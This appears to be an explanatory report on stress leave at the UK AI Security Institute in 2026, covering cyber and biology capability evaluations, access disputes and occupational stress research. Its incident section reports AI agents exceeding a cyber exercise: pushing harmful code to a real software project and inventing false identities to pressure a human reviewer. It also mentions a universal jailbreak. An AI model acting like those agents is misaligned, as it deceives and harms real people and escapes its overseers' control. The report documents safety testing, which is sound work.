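They then run a model on all the tasks and estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. To keep the comparison fair, every model gets at most 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Staff then fit an exponential curve to the best models' results over time to estimate how long this task length takes to double.

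In November 2025 the Institute put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The difference is large over a year:

8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times longer

4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times longer

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

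Other groups have published similar rates. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, estimated 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But all three groups use METR's general method, so a flaw in it could affect every estimate.

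The estimates are least reliable for the newest models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its ability.

### Simulated attacks in spring and summer 2026

A real attack involves many steps on several computers. AISI tests models on such attacks with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own. One, called The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

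Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, also reports a 73 per cent success rate on separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better. It also solved Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial control systems, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

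| Published | Model | Range | Attempts | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 10 | 6 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 10 | 3 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 |
| December 2026 (after the stress report) | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 12, of which 11 finished | 11 |
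| December 2026 (after the stress report) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 | 12 |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for two companies' models solving a range that no earlier model had finished.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI considers models' hacking ability partly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a developer could make a model better at hacking without trying to.

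In July, AISI reported that open-weight models were catching up. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and about as well on the ranges as those from seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Such a model can also be cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt at a range at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

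If the same lag held, open-weight models would reach abilities like Mythos Preview's between August and November 2026. AISI warned against projecting this way because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, which open models might not repeat on the same schedule. Still, a tester who made the projection in July would have had reason to worry about the autumn.

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", a level in the company's safety rules. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In an outside test on real software and hardware in September, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in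 the top category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

### Zero Energy, a later result

AISI published its most dramatic cyber result on 1 December 2026, ten weeks after the Financial Times article, so that result cannot explain the leave.

Zero Energy is a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for the model to find, and it had much stronger protections, such as software that detects attacks on individual computers. The models started without an account on the company's systems and had to gain administrative control of the research division's computers.

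GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve out of twelve is much firmer evidence than three out of ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78 per cent, it would succeed in all 12 attempts only about one time in 20.

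GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to complete the UK's hardest cyber range. Its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the range to last much longer.

The test was still easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, listed many of AISI's own caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) nevertheless describes a rapid advance since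 April, which seems fair, because GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress even with those advantages.

### Biology and chemistry

The main public biology results are older. They come from the December 2025 trends report, so the testers had known about them for at least nine months when the Financial Times article appeared.

AISI compared models with people who had PhDs or equivalent experience. On its open-ended biology questions, the experts scored 38 per cent. The best models first passed them in early 2024 and by 2025 scored up to 60 per cent higher, which works out at about 61 per cent of the marks. The gap was wider on questions about fixing failed experiments. Biology experts scored 44 per cent on these, and the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher, or a little over 80 per cent of the marks.

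For a long time models were much worse at giving advice from photographs, such as a picture of a contaminated dish. They first beat experts at this in mid-2025. They still struggled with some longer tasks, including designing a plasmid from start to finish. Plasmids are small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering.

AISI tested whether models can help beginners, which high scores on written questions do not show. It asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses, some using frontier models and others only the internet. The odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

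Odds compare the number of people who succeed with the number who fail, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the number who succeed by less than 4.7. If 20 in every 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which means that about 54 in every 100 would succeed with AI, or 2.7 times as many.

In other studies, AISI found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but that may be partly because the more determined novices asked more questions.

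AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had tested by December 2025. Biology safeguards were among the strongest, but the experts broke them in about seven hours even on a model that took 40 times as much effort as another.

### AI-designed viruses

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used a specialised AI model to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The researchers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the model's training data. Bacteriophages may be useful in medicine, for instance against antibiotic-resistant infections.

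This was a different kind of AI from the general-purpose models in the trends report. Specialists with a laboratory did the work, so it also provides little evidence of what a novice could do.

AISI published two studies of specialised biology models on 26 October 2026, too late to explain the leave. One found that leaving dangerous data out of training made open-weight protein models safer, but that further training could undo this. The other tested whether AI agents could rebuild published biology tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will give less protection.

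### Three possible sources of distress

Such work could upset staff because these results alarm them, because the material itself is disturbing, or because they cannot talk about what they know. An employer would need a different remedy for each cause.

Some of AISI's work involves disturbing subjects. In December 2025, for example, it published its approach to preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its staff do not necessarily view such images, since they work on the problem with outside experts and other parts of government. Cyber and biology testers mostly read computer commands and laboratory instructions, which are dangerous but not gruesome. None of the available accounts of the Financial Times article attributes the stress to viewing disturbing material.

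The belief that the results point to serious future harm has the best support, because it fits the alarm about abilities and rollout in Fisher's summary. People who worry about rollout are worried about consequences, since a dangerous ability matters more if millions of people are about to get it. That summer, the staff had also seen AI agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

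The available accounts do not name secrecy as a cause of the stress. It may have made the alarm harder to live with, but this is a guess. AISI limits who knows about each pre-deployment test, and it withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks even when it publishes the scores. In the later Zero Energy tests, AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published the results on 1 December, so for 18 days the testers presumably could not tell their families why they were worried.

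Staff can be distressed by a danger even if they are wrong about it, but whether they are right affects what would help them. Better information might relieve their alarm if it was exaggerated, but reassurance from a manager would not help much if it was justified.

### Whether the alarm was justified

Public scepticism was strongest about Mythos Preview. Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests and had launched without causing a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, examined the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.

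The sceptics had a stronger case about finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the maintainers already had. The security start-up AISLE said that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview.

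Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend on exploits, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It concluded that the model's cyber abilities were more than hype. Part of the disagreement came from people comparing GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's own test results alongside about a dozen other benchmarks, so it is not fully independent support for the Institute's view.

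The same abilities help defenders. At 21 organisations, many more serious flaws were found after Mythos Preview's release, and the number in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Some of the increase may reflect money more than ability, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work. AISI has also used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform.

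It is less clear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of earlier research, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. These arguments concern cyber conflict in general, so they do not settle the question for AI. On 21 September 2026, the day before the Financial Times article, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that AI favoured attackers because defenders could not yet use it as freely. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, also noted that software companies had been fixing flaws at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

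The absence of a wave of attacks was less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Nobody could tell from it what would happen once many people had a similar model. By September the testers had good reason to be alarmed about cyber risks, even though they could not know how much harm would follow.

The public case for alarm is weaker in biology. Someone with workable written instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI's laboratory studies suggest that models can supply some of the skill, but AISI has published much less about those studies than about its written tests.

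The NCSC's later statements give some support to both sides. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, though experts had still not seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that AI let them work faster, more persistently and at a lower cost but gave them no new abilities (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). After the Zero Energy results, the agency took a stronger line in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to reassess their risks.

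## The testing incident and the disputes over access in 2026

One of the Institute's cyber tests went wrong eight weeks before the Financial Times article on staff stress appeared. In September, Anthropic launched a new model without letting the Institute test it.

### The incident of 28 July

On the morning of Tuesday 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The people running the test began checking the agents' activity within minutes. They found that one agent, while trying to solve a cyber exercise, had tried to get harmful code accepted into a real, public software project. It had also invented false identities to pressure the project's human reviewer, who refused the code.

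Staff ended every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). They also stopped all related tests and switched off internal access to the most capable models.

The exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff counted 19 such actions.

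| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about one run in five. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the isolated system it was running in.

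Some of AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as was common in such tests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to solve within the rules. The Institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

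It also had no system for monitoring this kind of test as it ran. The unsanctioned actions began on Saturday 25 July, so they may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

### The work that followed

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after detecting it. It also published a 35-page technical report, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. By then, staff had searched the records of all 122 runs, using software and expert readers. They had worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had dealt with. They had also contacted other affected people and organisations.

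Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether that summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. That idea is hard to reconcile with AISI's report, much of which is about the Institute's own mistakes.

In its August disclosure, AISI also committed staff to auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and to helping Anthropic and OpenAI investigate why the agents had acted as they did. The audit could have been large, because AISI had been testing models for almost three years, but the Institute did not say how many tests it would include. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, though the two had not yet agreed on its scope.

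The riskiest cyber tests stopped while staff built new protections: tighter control over internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and changes to test design. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had finished the first phase and could resume most of its testing that week. Several of its teams worked on the changes with help from the NCSC, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

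If the halt began on the day of the incident, it lasted about nine weeks. The Financial Times article therefore appeared about a week before the halt ended.

The halt did not necessarily give staff a rest. Some who would have been running tests were presumably building protections instead, and other testing continued, including the pre-deployment test of GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, AISI reported that this model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. So within two months, staff had built a new test for the kind of behaviour seen in July.

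The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists six posts between 7 and 23 July, only one between the incident report and 28 September, and six in October. The gap suggests that the incident took up staff time, but August is a holiday month, and AISI often publishes research long after doing it.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from cyber tests, which it blamed on a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment. It then paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to the US radio station WDEZ. For part of August, AISI probably could not have run such tests on a new Anthropic model even if its own systems had been ready.

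On 23 October, more than 12 weeks after the incident, AISI published its study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, examined all nine Mythos 5 runs. At least some AISI staff were therefore still working on the incident a month after the stress report.

### The model that Anthropic withheld

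The US government was already influencing who could use new American models before AISI lost access to one. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the government was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI still had some access despite these limits, since it was testing Mythos 5 in late July.

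Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted the model to AISI, although similar US organisations had received it. ITPro described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

AISI can often make up for a missed pre-deployment test by testing the model after its release. It could not do so with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had made the model available only to selected US organisations. The Institute had therefore lost access to the model altogether, at least for a time.

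Anthropic did not answer ITPro's request for an explanation before the article appeared. But it had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible". This suggests the US government was involved in the restriction, though Anthropic did not say so directly.

British officials worried about a wider protectionist trend among US technology companies. They feared that only the US government would get to review frontier models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

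In public, the government was more relaxed. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and other companies, citing the recent test of GPT-6 Astra. On 9 September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked the prime minister about the withheld model in the House of Commons. Burnham answered in general terms, agreeing that AI posed risks to national security but adding that it could also help to keep people safe. The press agency report carried by AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, quotes nothing from him about the model itself.

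### The White House request

On 22 September, the day of the stress report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber-security policy.

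A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and that OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the Institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

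AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which seems to conflict with the official's claim about existing policy. The claim could still be true if US testers had examined the model before OpenAI gave it to AISI.

Accounts differ on how far the companies complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the reports to mean that AISI would not get the models released on 22 September. That would make Opus 5.5 the second model Anthropic had withheld in a month. Stan reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, giving Mythos 5.1 as the example. Stan's account is safer because neither company had explained what it did with the September models.

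The White House had asked only for a delay, but a delay could affect pre-deployment testing almost as much as a permanent ban. If a developer allows eight days for outside testing and CAISI takes a week, as it did with Opus 4.6, AISI has one day left.

### Where access stood in December

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so US developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report on the Telegraph's story carried by the Straits Times, added that the companies and Trump's representatives had not immediately responded to requests for comment. The same day, Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) called the change "a big win for the UK" and reported that Britain was preparing to call for international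 regulation of AI.

Both accounts relied on the Telegraph, so they do not independently confirm its report. AISI's later work is better evidence, at least for OpenAI. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, and *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) covered the results on 2 December.

AISI's access to Anthropic's models was less clear. The two were still cooperating in October, when they published investigations together, but these concerned a model that AISI had tested in July. As of early December, there was no clear public evidence that Anthropic had given AISI Mythos 5.1 or resumed giving AISI new models before release.

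Even a full return to the earlier arrangement would leave AISI dependent on American decisions. Five weeks after the reported reversal, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still thought the Institute's way of working "has been under threat". They also credited its pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI therefore had a good case for access but no way to require it, and the White House could make the same request again.

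### The committee's complaint

In July, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee also asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to de Zoete to complain that AISI had not confirmed the request until that week. AISI then offered a date during the autumn break for party conferences, when the MPs would be unavailable.

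Byrne (2026), in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and also sent the letter to the AI minister.

The slow reply may not mean that the organisation was overstretched. Byrne wrote that the request was made "almost two months" before the letter, probably in the first half of July, before the testing incident. The reorganisation of government that month may also have made it unclear who should approve the meeting. Managers and parliamentary staff usually handle such requests, so the delay is weak evidence of the testers' workload. The letter also gives only the committee's side.

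### Whether these events explain the leave

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July | The government announces AISI's move to the Cabinet Office |
| 28 July | AISI detects and contains the testing incident |
| 4 August | AISI discloses the incident |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1, which AISI has not tested |
| 7 September | Byrne complains about AISI's slow reply |
| 9 September | News outlets report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 |
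| **22 September** | **The Financial Times reports stress leave at AISI** |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 1 October | AISI announces that it can resume most testing |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish their investigations of the incident |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its Zero Energy results for OpenAI's newest models |

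The dates of the absences are not public, so it is unclear whether the leave is connected with the events before 22 September. A fit note can cover three months, so somebody on leave on that date could have been away since late June, five weeks before the incident. Other absences may have begun in September.

The available summaries of the Financial Times article mention only tight testing schedules and alarm about AI as causes of the stress leave. The July incident and the withheld model were already public when the article appeared, so the newspaper's sources could have mentioned either without revealing a secret. Their absence is slight evidence against either being a main cause, but the summaries are short and may have left them out.

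The White House request is the least likely explanation, because it became public two days after the article. Some staff may have known about it earlier, but only if the companies or officials had told them.

The July incident could have contributed to both reported causes. It created urgent work, and it gave staff a direct example of agents deceiving real people without being instructed to. Whoever told a reporter that colleagues were alarmed by AI's growing abilities may have had that incident in mind. AISI wrote that it had not expected behaviour this severe. But the incident cannot account for all of the alarm, because biology researchers reportedly shared it.

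The halt is harder to reconcile with the complaint about schedules. If the pressure came mainly from the riskiest cyber tests, it should have eased in August and September, when AISI was not running them. Staff may still have been worn out from the spring and early summer, or the repair work may have been just as demanding. Alternatively, the pressure may have come mostly from tests that continued, such as those on GPT-6 Astra.

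Losing access to a model could free up staff time but waste any preparation specific to that model. In the invented example of eight testers with ten working days, a cancelled test would free 80 person-days, enough to catch up on other work or take a holiday. A manager who does not know whether a model will arrive also has to decide whether to keep people free for it.

The work may also feel less useful. For researchers who took a pay cut, much of the job's appeal is the chance to find dangers before the public encounters them. A tester who already worries about a powerful new model might find being shut out worse than being overworked. This is speculation about how people might react, and no AISI employee has publicly described the access disputes this way.

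Monthly absence figures would help to distinguish between these explanations. If absences began rising in the spring, neither the incident nor the withheld model could have started the rise. A sharp rise in August would make the incident a more plausible cause.

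## What research says about stress in work of this kind

Without absence figures from AISI, research on other workers is the best guide to whether its working conditions could make people ill. A brief search in early December 2026 found no study of stress among government AI testers, so anything below about AISI's staff is inferred from research on other jobs.

### Demands and control

Robert Karasek published the demand and control model in 1979, and researchers still use it widely. Demands include too much work, too little time and conflicting instructions. Control means freedom to decide how to do the job, and the chance to learn and use skills. Together they give four kinds of job:

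| | High control | Low control |
|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | Active job | Job strain |
| **Low demands** | Low-strain job | Passive job |

The model predicts that high demands do the most harm when workers have little control. Someone with too much to do but plenty of freedom can reorder tasks or drop the least useful ones. Without that freedom, they cannot reduce the pressure. Over months, they may sleep badly, exercise less and see less of their friends, and long exposure to stress may disturb the body's hormone system. All of these are linked to depression, although Madsen, Nyberg and colleagues (2017), in *Job strain as a risk factor for clinical depression*, note that the exact pathways are unknown. A later version of the model added support from colleagues and managers, which should reduce the harm.

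Researchers measure demands and control with a questionnaire. Madsen and colleagues counted a worker as having job strain if their score was above their study's median for demands and below it for control. By that definition, 16.6 per cent of workers had job strain. The label therefore depends on how a worker compares with others in the same study, not on a fixed level of pressure.

### Effort and reward

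Johannes Siegrist developed the other main model after interviewing men who had survived heart attacks. Many had put great effort into their jobs and then suffered a blow to their status, such as a broken promise of promotion. In the model, illness becomes more likely when someone keeps putting in high effort for little reward. In *Effort–reward imbalance at work and health*, Siegrist (2026) lists three kinds of reward: pay, status (job security and promotion prospects) and esteem.

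Researchers divide a worker's average effort score by their average reward score. A hypothetical worker who averages 3.2 out of 4 for effort and 2.5 for reward has a ratio of 1.28. A ratio above 1 means effort exceeds reward, and researchers usually treat workers with scores in the highest third or quarter as at risk.

The model also includes over-commitment, a personal tendency to put too much of oneself into work. It can come from a person's own motivation or from the way the job is organised. Siegrist expects it to harm health by itself and to make an imbalance worse.

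### How much these conditions raise the risk of sick leave

In *Psychosocial Stressors at Work and the Risk of Sickness Absence*, Duchaine, Aubé and colleagues (2020) tested both models against absences due to a mental disorder diagnosed by a doctor. They combined 13 studies with 130,056 participants in total. Each study measured working conditions, then followed the workers to see who went on leave.

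| Condition at work | Studies | Participants | Relative risk of absence (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward | 3 | 38,659 | 1.76 (1.49–2.08) |
| Effort–reward imbalance | 3 | 38,659 | 1.66 (1.37–2.00) |
| Job strain | 8 | 81,284 | 1.47 (1.24–1.74) |
| Low control | 5 | 37,606 | 1.25 (1.02–1.53) |
| High demands | 7 | 74,951 | 1.23 (1.04–1.45) |
| Low support | 9 | 47,140 | 1.12 (0.99–1.26) |

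A relative risk of 1.47 means workers with job strain were 47 per cent more likely to go on leave with a mental disorder than workers without it. Even if job strain caused the whole difference, about 100 of every 147 such absences among strained workers would be expected without it. The research therefore cannot show that work caused any one person's leave.

It also can't establish much from a handful of absences. Suppose that all 250 of AISI's staff had job strain, compared with 16.6 per cent of an ordinary workforce. If a worker without job strain has a risk of 1, then:

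Average risk in an ordinary workforce: 0.834 × 1 + 0.166 × 1.47 ≈ 1.08

AISI's risk compared with that average: 1.47 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.36

On the earlier estimate based on DSIT's figures, about 2.1 people in 250 would be away with mental ill-health on a typical day. If everyone at the Institute had job strain, that would rise to about 2.9, and the chance of at least three people being away at once would rise from 35 to about 55 per cent. This assumes that the link between job strain and mental ill-health is entirely causal and that absences are of the usual length. Having several people on leave at once would be fairly likely with or without job strain, so it is only weak evidence of strain.

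The studies are also an imperfect match for AISI. Most come from continental Europe and Canada, and they cover jobs from manufacturing to nursing. The only one on IT workers, from Japan, found a lower risk among those with job strain (0.44), but this is weak evidence because the confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 1.21. Another study found a stronger link among senior non-manual staff (1.70) than among manual workers (1.49). There is therefore no good reason to assume that well-paid specialists are immune.

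Strained workers who resign before they become ill don't appear in the absence figures, so the studies would underestimate the effect. This could matter at AISI, where many technical staff could find better-paid jobs in industry.

### The problem with self-reported conditions

In these studies, doctors diagnosed the illness but workers rated their own jobs. Someone who is already becoming depressed may see an ordinary workload as overwhelming. If that person later goes on leave, the data will show a link between job strain and illness even if the job did not help cause it.

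Madsen and colleagues found signs that job strain and depressive symptoms may influence each other. Among workers without depressive symptoms, those with job strain were 39 per cent more likely to have symptoms later. Among workers without job strain, those with depressive symptoms were 46 per cent more likely to report job strain later.

Madsen and colleagues also found a weaker link between job strain and clinical depression than earlier research suggested. Six published studies gave a relative risk of 1.77. The team then analysed unpublished data on about 120,000 people from 14 studies, including Whitehall II, a long-running study of British civil servants, and found a relative risk of 1.27. Over an average of 14 years, hospitals treated depression in 9.8 of every 1,000 workers with job strain and 7.8 of every 1,000 without it. The two estimates may differ because journals are more likely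 to publish striking results, and because hospital records miss milder cases, which may be the ones that job strain affects most.

When the researchers adjusted for the number of depressive symptoms each worker had at the start, the link between job strain and later illness almost disappeared (1.03). Existing low mood may explain both the complaints about work and the later illness. Alternatively, job strain may have already caused those early symptoms, in which case adjusting for them would remove part of the real effect. When the researchers instead excluded everyone with marked symptoms at the start, the figure was 1.25, though the confidence interval was consistent with no effect.

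*Are depressive disorders caused by psychosocial stressors at work?* (Mikkelsen, Coggon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies and found a relative risk of only 1.14 for job strain and 1.53 for effort–reward imbalance, according to *Psychological distress is more common in some occupations*. The link with effort–reward imbalance has held up better than the link with job strain. Siegrist combined 20 reports and found that imbalance was associated with about a 65 per cent higher risk of depression, but Siegrist invented the model and is not a neutral judge of it. Workers also report their own effort and reward, and few researchers have tested whether correcting an imbalance improves health.

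Working conditions can affect whether someone takes sick leave even when they did not cause the illness. *Psychosocial and organisational work factors as predictors of sickness absence* covers 3,795 Swedish workers who already had a common mental disorder. About 22 per cent of those with job strain had an absence of more than two weeks, compared with 16 per cent of the others. A tester whose depression began with a bereavement might therefore be able to keep working in a calm month but not during a rushed test.

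### Both models applied to a tester

The following is inference, since nobody has published questionnaire results for AISI's staff.

A tester with a few days to examine a new model faces high demands, and a worrying result adds work before the same deadline. Control is harder to judge. AISI's researchers design their own tests, choose how to score them and keep learning new things, all of which count as control in the questionnaires. By that measure, many of them may have active jobs, which, according to the model, are less harmful than job strain.

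Staff have much less control over timing. The developer sets the release date, and the test plan is largely fixed before access begins. Job strain is therefore most likely during the test itself, especially for junior staff carrying out somebody else's plan. A questionnaire sent out in a quiet month could miss it. Most studies measure working conditions only once, according to *An Integrated Analysis of Informal Caregiving and Psychosocial Work Stressors*, so they provide little evidence about jobs in which pressure comes in bursts.

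A tester's lack of power over the release does not fit Karasek's model well, because control in his sense is about how people do their work, not what others do with the results. A building inspector, for example, can have complete freedom over how to inspect a building but no power to close it.

The effort and reward model fits this powerlessness better, though it too needs some adapting. It compares what people give with what they expected to get, so staff who knowingly took a large pay cut to join AISI may not feel cheated over pay. But many presumably expected the work to be useful. If a company releases an AI model with a serious problem unfixed, or withholds one that staff had prepared to test, staff have made the effort without getting that reward. This would resemble the broken promises in Siegrist's early interviews.

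But the model's three rewards don't include usefulness, so the standard questions could miss this disappointment. Testers do get some of the reward they came for, though, because developers have fixed weaknesses that AISI found and MPs have praised its work. Over-commitment may be the larger risk for people who took a pay cut because they thought the work was urgent.

### AI red teamers

The closest published comparison is with red teamers at AI companies, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) described empirical research on how the work affects them psychologically as scarce. Microsoft's AI red team acknowledged in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material.

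Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that started only after the product had been built, and four described testing just before release. One tester recalled that by the fifth day the boss was hinting that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. When another team got into the systems behind a weather-prediction product, furious managers ordered the team to stop.

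Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester told the researchers that staff had to look after their own mental health. Some of the worst distress came from labelling graphic or pornographic images for hours at a time.

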